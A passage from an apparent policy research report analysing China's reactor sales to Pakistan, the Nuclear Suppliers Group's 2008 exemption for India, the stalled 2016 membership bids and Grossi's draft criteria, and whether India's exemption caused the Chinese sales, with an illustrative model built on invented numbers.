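Curtis, then at the Heritage Foundation, argued that the mild American response in 2010 had probably emboldened China and made the Karachi sale harder to oppose. That is plausible, but China had gone ahead in 2010 despite a clear objection, and a sharper one probably would not have changed its decision. Curtis also proposed that the United States offer Pakistan other energy sources. The State Department was already considering help with a dam on the upper Indus that would cost about $12 billion and generate 4,500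 megawatts, roughly twice as much as the Karachi reactors. Pakistani contacts of the Carnegie Endowment (2013) denied that Washington was trying to substitute dams for reactors.

India spoke more openly about the Karachi reactors than it had about Chashma 3 and 4, but its officials took different positions. On 19 October 2013 its foreign secretary, Sujata Singh, called the reactors "a matter of concern for India". The deputy national security adviser said that "every country is entitled to progress" and that the reactors were for civilian use. *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, from IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, quotes both officials and says that India reportedly also raised its objections with China privately.

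In May 2015 Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, told senators that NSG members had agreed in 2004 to exempt only the Chinese projects then under way, and that "there was not agreement that that was an open-ended clause", as the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2023) records. The United States therefore considered more reactors "not consistent with the rules". Countryman's testimony is better evidence than the anonymous recollections of 2010 and 2011, because he was a named official speaking in public. But he did not say that China had promised to stop, and the lack of agreement on an open-ended exemption could mean only that nobody discussed the question.

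In a 2016 report, the Arms Control Association gave China a failing grade for its nuclear export controls, citing the reactor sales. Hua's defence that August was a reply to the Association's report.

The American position has not changed since, but officials seem to repeat it less often. Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), updated on 19 May, states that the United States accepts only the first two reactor projects as consistent with China's commitments to the NSG. This is a summary for Congress, not a new State Department protest. It counts five reactors at Chashma, including the one under construction, and does not mention Karachi. The 2023 edition supported the same point with Countryman's testimony from eight years earlier.

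The United States has penalised other Chinese exports. The Congressional Research Service lists sanctions in 2023 and 2024 on companies that supplied Pakistan's missile programme. In March 2025 the Commerce Department also restricted exports to a Chinese company for "contributions to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities". None of the listed measures was imposed for the sale of a power reactor. These priorities make sense if the main worry is Pakistan's arsenal, since the power reactors are open to inspectors, but they also mean that China has faced very few consequences for the reactor sales.

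The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement for Chashma 5 in March 2026, unanimously according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Dawn reported that Pakistan was one of the board's 35 members. India's ambassador delivered a statement on nuclear safety at that week's session for a group of developing countries, according to G-77 and China (2026). Some members may still have voiced reservations in the closed meeting. Even members that fully supported the agreement did not necessarily approve of the sale, as the American vote of 2011 had shown. Pakistan's foreign ministry nonetheless presented the vote as a sign of "the international community's continued confidence".

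The public dispute that week was about India's uranium supply. Canada and India had announced a $2.6 billion uranium deal on 2 March. On 5 March, the day after the board's decision, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the deal "yet another country-specific exception" and argued that imported uranium would free India's own uranium for weapons. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to the fuel that China supplies for Pakistan's reactors. ANI's *MEA rejects Pakistan's statement on India-Canada deal* (2026) reports that India's foreign ministry responded on 12 March by attacking Pakistan's record of secret nuclear sales. The ministry's spokesman did not use the opportunity to raise Chashma 5.

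### What Pakistan and the sellers gained

Nuclear power supplied about 3.6 percent of Pakistan's electricity in 2013, according to Curtis. The Pakistani foreign ministry put the share at 18.3 percent for the year to March 2026, and in November World Nuclear News put it at about 17 percent. The ministry also said the reactors had run at more than 90 percent of capacity on average.

Most of this electricity comes from reactors that the United States thinks China should not have sold. Chashma 3 and 4 and the two Karachi units make up 2,880 of the 3,530 megawatts in operation, or about 82 percent. If all six reactors run at similar rates, the disputed four provide around 15 of the 18 percentage points. A future Pakistani government could hardly give up these reactors to satisfy other suppliers.

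The programme is still far smaller than Pakistan planned. An undated IAEA profile of Pakistan, written while the Karachi units were under construction, gives a target of 8,800 megawatts by 2030. Chashma 5 will bring the total to 4,730 megawatts if it starts on time. Pakistan also has a target of 40,000 megawatts by 2050, which it is unlikely to reach, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*. The national plan to 2035 contains no reactor after Chashma 5. Chinese sales may therefore pause, but probably because of Pakistan's budget or electricity demand rather than pressure from the NSG.

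Pakistan was the first foreign customer for CNNC's most important design. Having reactors running abroad helps a company export more, and CNNC has had two running at Karachi since 2022. "It did not take long for us from introducing this technology to exporting it", Wang said in 2015. At the reported prices, the Karachi and Chashma 5 deals are together worth more than $14 billion. The profit is less certain because China is lending Pakistan most of the money and depends on Pakistan to repay it.

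Reactor builders from other countries gained nothing in Pakistan, because the NSG's full-scope safeguards rule still keeps them out. India, by contrast, can buy from every NSG member, which allowed its uranium deal with Canada. China relied on its own agreement with Pakistan and so kept a market without competitors. An NSG exemption for Pakistan would have let Russian, French and South Korean companies bid against CNNC.

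## Common criteria and the rival bids to join the suppliers' group

Some American analysts thought that in 2008 Washington should have proposed conditions that any country in India's position could meet, rather than an exemption for India alone. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, said the United States "made it seem as if we were favoring our new best friend", according to Eurasia Review's *Expansion Of NSG*. He would have opened American nuclear cooperation to any nuclear-armed state outside the NPT that met certain criteria.

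### The Carnegie proposal

*A Criteria-Based Approach to Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan* (Dalton, Hibbs and Perkovich, 2011) applied this idea to China's reactor sales. The Carnegie Endowment analysts published their proposal on 22 June, the day before the NSG met at Noordwijk. China was then reviewing its own reactor programme after the Fukushima accident, and the analysts suggested that it use the pause to reconsider its terms for Pakistan.

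Under their plan, the NSG would set conditions on which any state without full-scope safeguards could buy civil nuclear goods. China would put its current and future sales to Pakistan through that process and would no longer need the grandfather clause. The conditions would apply to trade, whatever the group later decided about membership.

At a seminar in Beijing that November, Toby Dalton told Chinese experts that Pakistan would first have to match India's 2008 commitments. He also wanted Pakistan to join the conventions on nuclear safety and nuclear terrorism, let outsiders review its plants, show restraint in making bomb material and do more against terrorism. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, he conceded that a treaty ending the production of such material would be difficult for Pakistan, whose plutonium output was growing.

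Dalton urged China to stop building at Chashma until better safety and security measures were in place. In return, foreign companies would license modern reactor technology to China, helping it become a major exporter, which he thought would be worth far more than the sale to Pakistan. One Chinese expert replied that an accident was unlikely because China had a perfect safety record. The Chinese side also suggested that the United States lead by example and build up the criteria in layers.

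Common criteria would have given the NSG a say over sales that China was making without it, and replaced the separate arguments that Russia, the United States and China had used for their partners with a single standard. But the criteria would also have rewarded countries for staying outside the NPT, since those countries could have bought the same reactors as treaty members that had given up nuclear weapons. India's exemption had already allowed this for one country, and a general rule would have extended it to any country that met the criteria. The group would have had to decide whether a country that left the treaty could qualify.

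Dalton's demand for restraint on bomb material partly answered this objection, because it would have required Pakistan to give up something it valued. The demand also made Pakistan less likely to qualify. Daniel Markey of the Council on Foreign Relations saw "zero chance" that Pakistan could get a deal like India's through Congress or the NSG, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington.

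Dalton wanted India and Pakistan to meet the same criteria. Another problem with this plan was that India could already buy from every supplier and had no reason to accept stricter conditions. To impose them, the group would have had to reopen the 2008 exemption, and any member friendly to India could have blocked that. The group could have agreed on criteria much more easily before it granted the first exemption.

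China did not take up the proposal. By 2013 it had its own large reactor design to export, so the offer of foreign technology had probably lost much of its appeal.

In March 2011 the Dutch official Henk Cor van der Kwast suggested a Chinese declaration that would have demanded much less. He told Horner that he was not predicting that China would request an exemption. The declaration is only loosely comparable to India's, because India was the buyer and made promises about its own conduct. China could promise to limit its later sales, but it could not promise that Pakistan would not test. India also made its promises to win the group's consent, which China was not seeking.

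### The applications of May 2016

The next dispute was over NSG membership. President Obama had promised in 2010 to support India's entry, and NSG members had discussed it informally since 2011. India's letter of application is dated 10 May 2016, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. On 18 May Pakistan told the IAEA that it would follow the NSG's guidelines, and the next day it applied to join, according to IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs 2024) cites participants who said that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India.

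The group's 2001 guidance on new members lists five factors that members should consider "among others", and the IAEA circular of May 2026 still contains them. A new member should be able to supply controlled goods, follow the guidelines, have an export control law and support non-proliferation. It should also belong to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement", and comply with it fully. India and Pakistan do not meet this last factor, but members may weigh it against the others. France was outside the NPT when it helped found the group.

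According to *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016), Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to several doubtful governments on 3 June asking them not to block a consensus on India. Four days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Shi Zhongjun, objected to any formal discussion of the two bids. He called NPT membership "one of the prerequisite factors", which is stricter than the wording of the guidance. The group held an extraordinary meeting in Vienna on 9 June and its annual meeting in Seoul from 20 to 24 June. It agreed only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the treaty.

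During the Seoul meeting, Hua Chunying, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the door to admission was open but members should first decide whether to change the criteria. Wang Qun, who headed the ministry's arms control department, said China would support neither India nor Pakistan until they followed the members' rules. In private China was more direct, according to participants cited by Hibbs. It would approve India's application only if doing so in effect opened the way for Pakistan's, because admitting one state from outside the NPT would discriminate against the others unless the same criteria applied to all. Pakistan had made much the same claim about India's safeguards agreement in 2008.

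An Indian spokesman blamed "one country" for the failure at Seoul and said that most of those who spoke had supported India. But diplomats told Kimball that several governments, including some that publicly backed India, had joined China in asking for more consultation. A Pakistani newspaper, the Daily Times, later named twelve members that reportedly wanted to agree on criteria first, including Brazil, Ireland, Switzerland and Russia, which openly supported India's bid. Dawn had reported before the Seoul meeting that most of the hold-outs opposed a "tailor-made" solution for an American ally.

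China was probably the only member willing to refuse India publicly, however much it damaged relations with New Delhi. The other members could support India out of politeness, knowing that China would block the bid, so it is hard to tell how many would have agreed to admit India without China's opposition.

### Grossi's draft

The South Korean chairman, Song Young-wan, asked his predecessor, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, to consult the members and outline a solution, The Wire reported. Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, worked closely with American officials on the solution, according to Hibbs. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016) reports that members discussed possible criteria in Vienna on 11 November. Grossi circulated a two-page draft on 6 December.

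The draft contained nine commitments for any applicant outside the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* lists them in full. One was a general pledge to work for disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which either India or Pakistan could have made easily. The other eight would have affected them differently.

| Commitment in the draft | India | Pakistan |
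|---|---|---|
| Separate civil from military sites and declare the civil ones to the IAEA | Already promised in 2008 | A new step |
| Put civil sites under safeguards and an additional protocol | Already promised in 2008 | Power reactors already under safeguards, but no additional protocol |
| Keep imported items, and anything derived from them, out of uninspected sites | Already a condition of its exemption | Already a condition of safeguards on the Chinese reactors |
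| Conduct no nuclear tests, and explain its policy on the test-ban treaty | Had a voluntary halt to testing, but had not signed the treaty | Same as India |
| Join a consensus of the other members on any later applicant from outside the NPT | Would protect Pakistan if India joined first | Would protect India if Pakistan joined first |

India could therefore claim to have met the terms already, while Pakistan had yet to meet some of them. The draft would also have left the two countries unequal as members. India could go on importing reactors under its exemption, but Pakistan, still without full-scope safeguards, would have needed an exemption of its own. The last commitment covered only applications for membership, so India, once a member, would apparently have been free to block that exemption.

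The promise was also weaker than it looked, because it only required the new member to join a consensus of all the others. Any other government could still keep Pakistan out, for its own reasons or as a favour to India. There is also an objection in principle, because a promise not to vote against an applicant compromises the consensus rule, as Hibbs points out, and in this case on one of the group's most important decisions.

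The Arms Control Association considered the terms far too weak for both countries. Every NSG member had signed the test-ban treaty, but under the draft, applicants only had to describe their plans for supporting it. If a member tested a nuclear weapon, the others would consult and might then suspend trade or end its membership, though that member might have been able to block the penalty. Japan's new nuclear agreement with India, by contrast, provided for automatic suspension, according to the Association.

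Pakistani critics objected to both the result and the process Grossi and Song had followed. A commentary in The Express Tribune accused them of consulting selected governments in secret, although the Seoul meeting had asked for an open process. Hibbs's account of Grossi's work with the Americans partly supports this charge. Hibbs also reports that one member government objected to the draft on procedural grounds and that others thought it favoured India.

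The draft met the demand for common criteria in form, since both applicants would have made the same nine commitments, but China's position did not change. Another foreign ministry spokesperson, Geng Shuang, said it was unchanged in June 2017, while the group was meeting in Bern, according to Newslaundry's *China says no to India's NSG membership, again* (2017). An essay on South Asian Voices, an online forum for analysts of the region, argued that common criteria would not get Pakistan in anyway and that the demand was really meant to tie India's bid to Pakistan's or block it. China's conduct fits this explanation. China may also have rejected Grossi's terms for the reason Pakistan gave, that he had written them to fit India.

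### Why a seat mattered

Joining the group would have changed little in either country's nuclear trade, since India already had its exemption and Pakistan would still have needed one. Hibbs reports that officials in supplier countries blamed India's law on liability for nuclear accidents for the failure of French and American reactor projects there. India and Pakistan both wanted the status of membership and a say in the group's rules.

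They also had reason to fear each other's veto. Pakistan's nuclear officials worried that India would block them permanently if it joined first, according to The News International's *Pakistan and the NSG*. The fear seems reasonable given India's response to Pakistan's 2023 application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also admits members by consensus. Despite support from Russia and China, the bid was still stalled in 2026 because India opposed it, according to Shrivastav's *Pakistan's BRICS Bid Stalls As India Opposes Entry Despite Russia, China Support*.

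The same rule explains why China responded to the American effort to admit India with a veto this time. China could sell Pakistan reactors without the group's consent, but it could not admit Pakistan to the NSG on its own. All it could do alone was block India, which required no loan or reactor, and no legal argument beyond the existing guidance. China had given way on India's exemption in 2008, but not on membership. One likely reason is that membership would have been harder to match and almost impossible to reverse, since India could then have vetoed decisions in Pakistan's favour.

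India had more success with export control groups that China does not belong to. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined three of them with American support: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials. Their rules were also easier for India to meet because none requires compliance with the NPT, so the Chinese veto does not fully explain the difference.

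### The bids up to December 2026

Neither India nor Pakistan had joined by December 2026. The Wire reported that the group's statement after its 2019 meeting in Kazakhstan repeated almost the same line about "technical, legal and political aspects" that it had used since the Seoul meeting. Jordan and Namibia have also applied and are still waiting.

By 2024 China was no longer the only obstacle. Hibbs found that a significant number of members, including some that officially supported India in principle, did not want to admit either India or Pakistan. One official said that India "has been difficult" in the export control groups it had joined. Pakistan belonged to none of those groups, and its continuing nuclear trade with Chinese suppliers worried some members. Neither India nor China was pressing for a decision. Hibbs still thought that neither applicant could get in unless China and India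 reached an understanding.

India passed a law in December 2025 that makes it easier for foreign companies to build reactors there. The law may help the trade that membership was supposed to promote, but EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* reported no sign that it would change China's mind. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered on behalf of the group's chairman at the NPT review conference in May 2026, described the group's work since 2022 but did not mention the applications. India was still collecting expressions of support. In June, during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

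In October, Pakistan and India were still making the arguments that had divided them since 2008. Pakistan protested against "discriminatory" exemptions and selective safeguards, according to Sputnik Arabic's *باكستان تحذر من تقويض نظام عدم الانتشار النووي وتتهم الهند بتعزيز ترسانتها* (2026). IANS reported in *India urges nations to prevent countries like Pakistan from acquiring weaponisable sensitive technology* (2026) that India had urged other countries at the United Nations to keep sensitive technology from states with links to terrorism, such as Pakistan.

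## Whether the India exemption caused the Chinese sales

Many critics of India's exemption blamed it for China's sale of Chashma 3 and 4. In its strong form, this claim is true only if China was unwilling to sell before the September 2008 vote and changed its mind afterwards because of the vote. The claim fails if China had already decided to sell, or would have sold anyway for another reason.

Pakistan's requests over the four years before the vote, and China's answers, are better evidence of whether the India exemption caused the sales than the short gap between the vote and the announcement.

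### Pakistani requests and Chinese answers, 2004 to 2008

China and Pakistan probably began talks on further reactors before the United States announced its plan for India in July 2005. In November 2006 IDSA's *Dynamics of China's Supply of Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan* said that China and Pakistan had been negotiating for a couple of years over several matters, including reactors for Chashma and Karachi. Joshi goes further and writes that preparations for the deal were already in place when the American plan became public. Joshi's source is Ashley Tellis, a Carnegie Endowment analyst who had helped to negotiate the American agreement with India and so had some interest in showing that it was not to blame for the Chinese sales.

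In 2005 a Chinese official attended the start of construction at Chashma 2 and promised continued help with civilian nuclear energy, according to Dawn's *Two nuclear power plants sought from China*. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, visited Beijing in February 2006 to ask for more reactors. Dawn reported that he wanted two of 325 megawatts each. *US Nod for Chashma III & IV*, published by C3S, an Indian institute that studies China, says he asked for six of 600 or 900 megawatts. It also says China agreed in principle to two small reactors, with four more to follow.

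Dawn's *China to sell 2 more N-power plants* (2006) reports that a senior Pakistani official also said after the visit that China had agreed in principle to sell two reactors for about $1.2 billion. The official said that Pakistan hoped to get them that year and that China would not give in to pressure from the NSG. But the official was anonymous and had a reason to exaggerate, because President Bush was due in Pakistan days later and Pakistan planned to ask him to let American investors build nuclear plants there. The official added that Pakistan might buy still more from China if the West kept hesitating. Musharraf made the same point in public, saying "We have substitutes" of his trip to Beijing, according to Jamestown Foundation's *China Responds to the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (2006).

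By August China was denying any such deal. Wang Xilin, the foreign ministry official who called the reports "nonsense", told American diplomats that China had no plans "at this time" to supply more reactors, according to the U.S. Embassy Beijing cable. He also said that China kept its relations with India and Pakistan on separate tracks, and that this did not mean doing the same thing for both countries at the same time. If Wang was describing policy, China did not yet accept that Pakistan should receive whatever India received.

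Pakistani officials remained confident through the autumn. They told reporters that China had agreed to four reactors and that they were asking for six, and Pakistan's atomic energy commission chose sites for all six. But on 22 November, Dawn reported that China's membership of the NSG was holding it back. China's president, Hu Jintao, arrived in Pakistan the next day. He offered general support for nuclear energy but announced no reactors.

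In April 2008 Musharraf went to China and asked for nuclear cooperation to continue. A week later the Chinese foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said in Islamabad that peaceful nuclear technology was Pakistan's right and that China would keep working with Pakistan. World Nuclear News' *China develops south Asian relationships* (2008) reported plans for four reactors of 320 megawatts, apparently two at Chashma and two at Karachi, and for as many as seven larger ones by 2030. Pakistan's development budget for the financial year beginning in July 2008 put a price on Chashma 3 and 4, so Pakistani planners had probably costed the two reactors before the NSG voted on India.

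The plan clearly predated the exemption, and if the Pakistani official was right, China's agreement in principle did too. But there is no sign that China made a final decision to go ahead between 2006 and the autumn of 2008.

### Why China held back in 2006

There are three explanations for China's caution in 2006, and they have different implications for the causal claim.

Wang and Dawn both pointed to China's obligations as an NSG member. If those obligations held China back, the NSG's full-scope safeguards rule was restraining it two years before the India exemption, and the exemption may well have removed that restraint.

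Pakistani diplomats gave a different reason at the time, saying that China was waiting to see whether the two governments and the NSG would approve the American deal with India. Hibbs reported this in a Carnegie brief of April 2010, a version of which appeared in Nuclear Monitor, an anti-nuclear newsletter. Joshi gives the same account but cites Hibbs's brief, so it is not independent evidence. On this account, China was waiting to see whether the sale would become easier and had not refused Pakistan.

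Curtis and Hamisevicz suggest that China wanted to avoid international condemnation while A. Q. Khan's network was still being investigated. By 2008 the scandal was four years old and Pakistan was treating it as closed, so China might have become more willing to sell reactors whether or not India received an exemption.

Joshi reads the 2006 cable as evidence that China's sale was a response to India's deal, since China denied any plan before the exemption and announced one after it. The cable fits the other two explanations about as well, because diplomats often deny deals they are still negotiating, and the phrase "at this time" left room for a later sale.

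### What China agreed to in October 2008

President Zardari went to Beijing in October 2008 wanting reactors and hoping that China would ask the NSG to exempt Pakistan, as the United States had done for India. B. Raman, a retired Indian official, wrote in C3S's *China Avoids NSG Waiver Intitiative in Favour of Pakistan* (2008) that the Chinese repeated the promise of two more reactors they had made to Musharraf but would not commit to seeking an exemption. Raman wrongly thought the reactors could not go ahead without one.

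Pakistan's foreign minister said the reactor agreement was among twelve accords signed during the visit, according to Fox News' *China to help Pakistan build 2 more power plants*. The two governments published a list of twelve documents that includes a satellite contract and a memorandum between their cricket boards, but nothing that mentions nuclear power. The reactors may have come under a general agreement on economic and technical cooperation, or officials may have left a nuclear document off the list. China may also have signed nothing specific and only repeated what it had told Musharraf in 2006.

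This weakens the timing as evidence. If China only repeated an old promise, its position had changed little by October 2008, and the real decision came with the financing and contracts of 2010. An unnamed Pakistani official told CBS at the time that China was not seeking "a head-on clash with anyone" and wanted to avoid a stiff American reaction. So the exemption may have reduced China's worry about criticism but had not removed it.

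### Chinese references to India

China's state media used the parity argument as early as 26 October 2005, when the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned that "other nuclear suppliers also have their own partners of interest" and good reason to copy the United States. The Jamestown Foundation took this to mean China and its friends. The article shows that people in Beijing had thought of matching the exemption almost three years before the NSG granted it. But China was trying to stop the American plan at the time, and warning that others would copy it was an obvious argument to make, whether or not China intended to copy it.

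Chinese officials were more careful. On 1 September 2008 the People's Daily printed another attack on the American proposal, in which a researcher called it a double standard. The next day a foreign ministry official told the American embassy that these were the writer's "private views only". U.S. Embassy Beijing's *MFA Says No Change in China's Position on Nuclear Supplier Group* (2008) described China's position as "calculated ambiguity". After the vote a ministry spokeswoman said that all nations were entitled to the peaceful use of nuclear energy, according to AFP's *China welcomes lifting of nuclear trade embargo on India* (2008). Her statement could reassure Pakistan, but it did not commit China to anything.

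The clearest Chinese reference to India came in April 2010, when Chinese officials said that political developments in South Asia, including the exemption, justified the sale to Pakistan, according to the version of Hibbs's brief in Nuclear Monitor. The officials are anonymous, and by September the ministry was citing only the 2003 agreement. China's reply to India's questions about the reactors, as India's foreign minister described it to the Lok Sabha, did not mention the exemption either.

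China was more willing to sell reactors in 2010 than in 2006, but its legal position was no better, so the change must have had another cause. It had the same old agreements in 2006 and did not use them to justify new reactors then, even though Wang mentioned the 1986 agreement as the basis for Chashma 2. China's claim that the sale was lawful without the exemption therefore does not prove that the exemption was irrelevant, though it is often taken as proof.

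### Other reasons to sell

China had been willing to take risks for Pakistan's nuclear programme long before anyone proposed an exemption for India. Between late 1994 and mid-1995, after China had joined the NPT, a Chinese company sent Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Kan cites press reports that 5,000 magnets, worth about $70,000, went to A. Q. Khan's laboratory. The Clinton administration considered sanctions but decided against them after China promised to help only safeguarded facilities. China's government said it had not known of the sale. If officials approved it, as the American intelligence chief reportedly believed, they risked losing far more than the sale was worth to help Pakistan.

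The usual explanation for China's help to Pakistan is its rivalry with India. A nuclear-armed Pakistan ties down Indian forces and attention, and this was as true in 1990 as in 2010. Because the rivalry was constant, it explains why China wanted to help Pakistan but not why it hesitated in 2006 and went ahead later. The American partnership with India may have made the rivalry matter more. In that case, the cause of the sales would be the new regional alignment, of which the NSG's vote was only one part.

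CNNC's need for work is a better rival explanation, because it changed over time. The company expected to finish Chashma 2 in 2011 and negotiated the next two reactors with Pakistan so that it would have work there afterwards, according to Nuclear Monitor. In 2006 China had chosen an American design from Westinghouse as the model for its future reactors at home, which probably made foreign orders more valuable to CNNC. In 2008 the government set up a new energy agency that favoured exports to Pakistan. Construction of Chashma 3 began the year Chashma 2 was finished, as one would expect if CNNC's schedule had set the date.

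### Four ways the exemption could have mattered

Even if China had its own reasons to sell, the exemption could still have influenced the decision in any of four ways, each of which would show up in different records.

One possibility is that China had already decided to sell and then used India's case as cover. Showing this would require a Chinese decision from before September 2008 and later statements to other suppliers that cited India. The remarks of April 2010 meet the second requirement, and the International Herald Tribune's *China Can't Break the Rules* (2010) called the exemption an "excuse". But the public record contains no decision from before September 2008, only reports of an agreement in principle. China's formal defence also left India out, so if China used the precedent as cover, it did so mostly in private.

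China could also have sold the reactors to compensate Pakistan for not getting an exemption like India's. Nuclear Monitor reports that after 2008 China came to support Pakistan's demands for compensation, though not for an exemption as broad as India's. The best evidence would be Chinese papers describing the reactors as a response to India's exemption. Comparing loan terms would also help. China's generous credit for Chashma 3 and 4 looks like a favour, but if China financed Chashma 2 just as generously in 2004, before the exemption, the terms were not a response to it. In any case, two small reactors from Pakistan's existing supplier were modest compensation.

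A third possibility is that the exemption made the rule less worth keeping, as Milhollin had warned in 2006. Edward Markey, a congressman who had led the opposition to the American deal, made a similar argument on the day Pakistan announced the reactors. His office's *With Nuclear Rules Weakened for US-India Deal, Other Countries Move* (2008) quotes him as saying that Bush had "weakened the rules for everyone else". If the exemption had this effect, one would expect Chinese officials to argue that the NSG's restraint no longer served China, and China to become careless about other export rules. Neither is apparent. China went to some trouble to claim that it was obeying the rule, which suggests that it still saw some value in the rule or in appearing to follow it.

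Finally, the exemption may have weakened the standing of China's critics. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, argued in Arms Control Law's *Nuclear Chickens Come Home to Roost in South Asia* (2013) that the United States had "very little moral high ground" left. He thought that China knew this and felt free to act. Joyner was judging from outside and cited no Chinese source, but in August 2010 several diplomats had made a similar point, telling the International Herald Tribune that China expected reciprocity for its consent in 2008, or a "face saver". Ideally, one would compare how the same governments reacted to the same kind of sale before and after 2008. The United States reacted more mildly to Russia's fuel sales to Tarapur once it had its own plan for India. For China there is no earlier sale to compare, because the other suppliers had accepted Chashma 2.

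The evidence is best for weaker standing, followed by compensation. The evidence that China had stopped valuing the rule is thin.

### A condition for matching

These effects can be put into a simple condition. A patron makes a matching exemption when

gain from the sale + value of parity > harm to the rule + cost of censure.

The gain includes money, work for the patron's industry and a stronger partner. The value of parity is the patron's extra gain from giving its partner what a rival's partner has received. Harm to the rule is what the patron loses when other suppliers feel freer to break it, perhaps by arming the patron's enemies. Censure includes protests, sanctions and lost cooperation on other matters.

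A rival's exemption can affect three of the four terms. It can make parity more valuable, because the patron wants to compensate its client for the rival's gain. If the exemption has already weakened the rule, breaking it again does less harm to the patron's own interests. Censure can also do the patron less harm, because it can cite the exemption as a precedent and its critics are in a weaker position to object.

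The numbers below are invented and use an arbitrary unit. They illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate China's actual interests.

| Invented case | Gain | Parity | Harm to rule | Censure | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, NSG has not decided on India | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Late 2008, NSG has exempted India | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | +2 |
| 2011, NSG had refused India, but CNNC needs work | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 | +1 |

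In this example, China does not sell in 2006 but does in 2008. No single change would have been enough. If only the value of parity had risen, the two sides would have been equal at 8. If only harm and censure had fallen, they would have been equal at 6. China sells because parity became valuable and harm, censure or both fell, so it would be misleading to ask which effect was the real cause.

The last row assumes that the NSG turned India down. China still makes the sale, three years later, because its industry needs the order more than before. If that row is roughly right, the exemption only hastened the sale. But if the gain had stayed at 8 or less, China would not have sold without the exemption, so the exemption would have caused the sale.

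China's restraint in 2006 does not show that the balance was negative then, because a patron may delay a sale that is already worth making if the sale could be worth more later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that selling in 2006 was worth 1 and that there was an even chance the NSG would exempt India. The later sale would be worth 4 with an exemption and 1 without it, or 2.5 on average. If the delay reduced that value by 1, waiting was worth 1.5, so China did better to wait even though it meant to sell whatever the NSG decided.

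This is close to what the Pakistani diplomats described. Hibbs (2010) said in *China Plans to Build Two Nuclear Reactors in Pakistan* that commercial talks were "very, very advanced" when the United States and India made their deal, and that China was "merely waiting for an opportunity". If so, the American plan may at first have delayed the Chinese sale by giving China a reason to wait for the vote.

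The condition wrongly treats China as a single decision-maker. CNNC got most of the gain from a sale, while the foreign ministry had to deal with the complaints. If the balance of influence between them had changed, the sale could have gone ahead without any change in the numbers.

### AUKUS

If one exemption tends to produce another, there should be other cases. The most obvious is AUKUS, the partnership under which the United States and Britain agreed in September 2021 to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia has joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, so the NSG's rule was not an obstacle. But standard safeguards agreements allow a country to withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection while using it for a non-explosive military purpose, such as powering a submarine. Australia would be the first country to use this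 provision.

China objected strongly to the AUKUS plan at the IAEA, arguing that it went against the purpose of the NPT, and Russia criticised it too. Yet neither is publicly known to have responded by promising nuclear-powered submarines to a non-nuclear-weapon member of the treaty. Russia did lease such submarines to India, but it began in the 1980s and agreed on the latest lease in 2019, two years before AUKUS. In 2025 South Korean newspapers reported that Russia had given North Korea reactor modules for a submarine. Nobody has confirmed this, and North Korea's help in the war against Ukraine would be a more likely reason than Australia's submarines.

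The condition may explain why China did not match AUKUS. India's exemption left Pakistan, its direct rival and China's close partner, visibly worse off. Australia has no comparable rival among China's partners, so China had little to gain from matching the deal. Doing so would also have meant sharing naval reactors, which are among the most closely guarded military technologies, whereas CNNC was eager to sell power reactors. China also benefited from leading the criticism of AUKUS, and it would have lost that benefit by making a similar transfer.

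AUKUS is therefore good evidence that one exemption does not automatically lead to a matching one, but only moderate evidence about what happens when a patron has an aggrieved partner. The first submarines are also not due until the 2030s, and a rival could still cite them as a precedent.

### The NSG's stricter rule on enrichment

After exempting India, the NSG also tightened paragraph 6 of its guidelines, which covers exports of plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel. The paragraph had called for restraint. Under the 2011 text, suppliers should not authorise these exports unless the buyer belongs to the NPT, complies with it fully, and has full-scope safeguards and, in most cases, an additional protocol. The chairman's letter in the IAEA circular lists China among the governments that made the change. It is dated 12 July 2011, less than three weeks after China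 defended Chashma 3 and 4 at Noordwijk.

The new rule excluded both India and Pakistan, because India's exemption did not cover paragraph 6. All the suppliers agreed to this stricter rule less than three years after the exemption, which would be hard to explain if the exemption had persuaded them that common rules were no longer worth keeping.

However, the 2011 change partly completed earlier negotiations. In 2008, members were already discussing a draft that required NPT membership. The Arms Control Association reported that the expectation of such a rule helped the United States persuade other governments not to demand a ban on these exports in India's exemption. Suppliers also gave up little by accepting the restriction, because few wanted to sell enrichment plants to anyone, and China lost no reactor sale by agreeing to it. The rule therefore shows that the damage did not spread to the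 most dangerous technology, but it provides little evidence about whether suppliers would still give up reactor sales they wanted to make.

### Started, hastened or excused

The exemption probably did not start the sales. Pakistan had been asking for more reactors since about 2004, and China had probably agreed to two in principle by February 2006. Even Hibbs, who wrote that the American deal had "opened the door" for China, describes a project that by then was ready to proceed.

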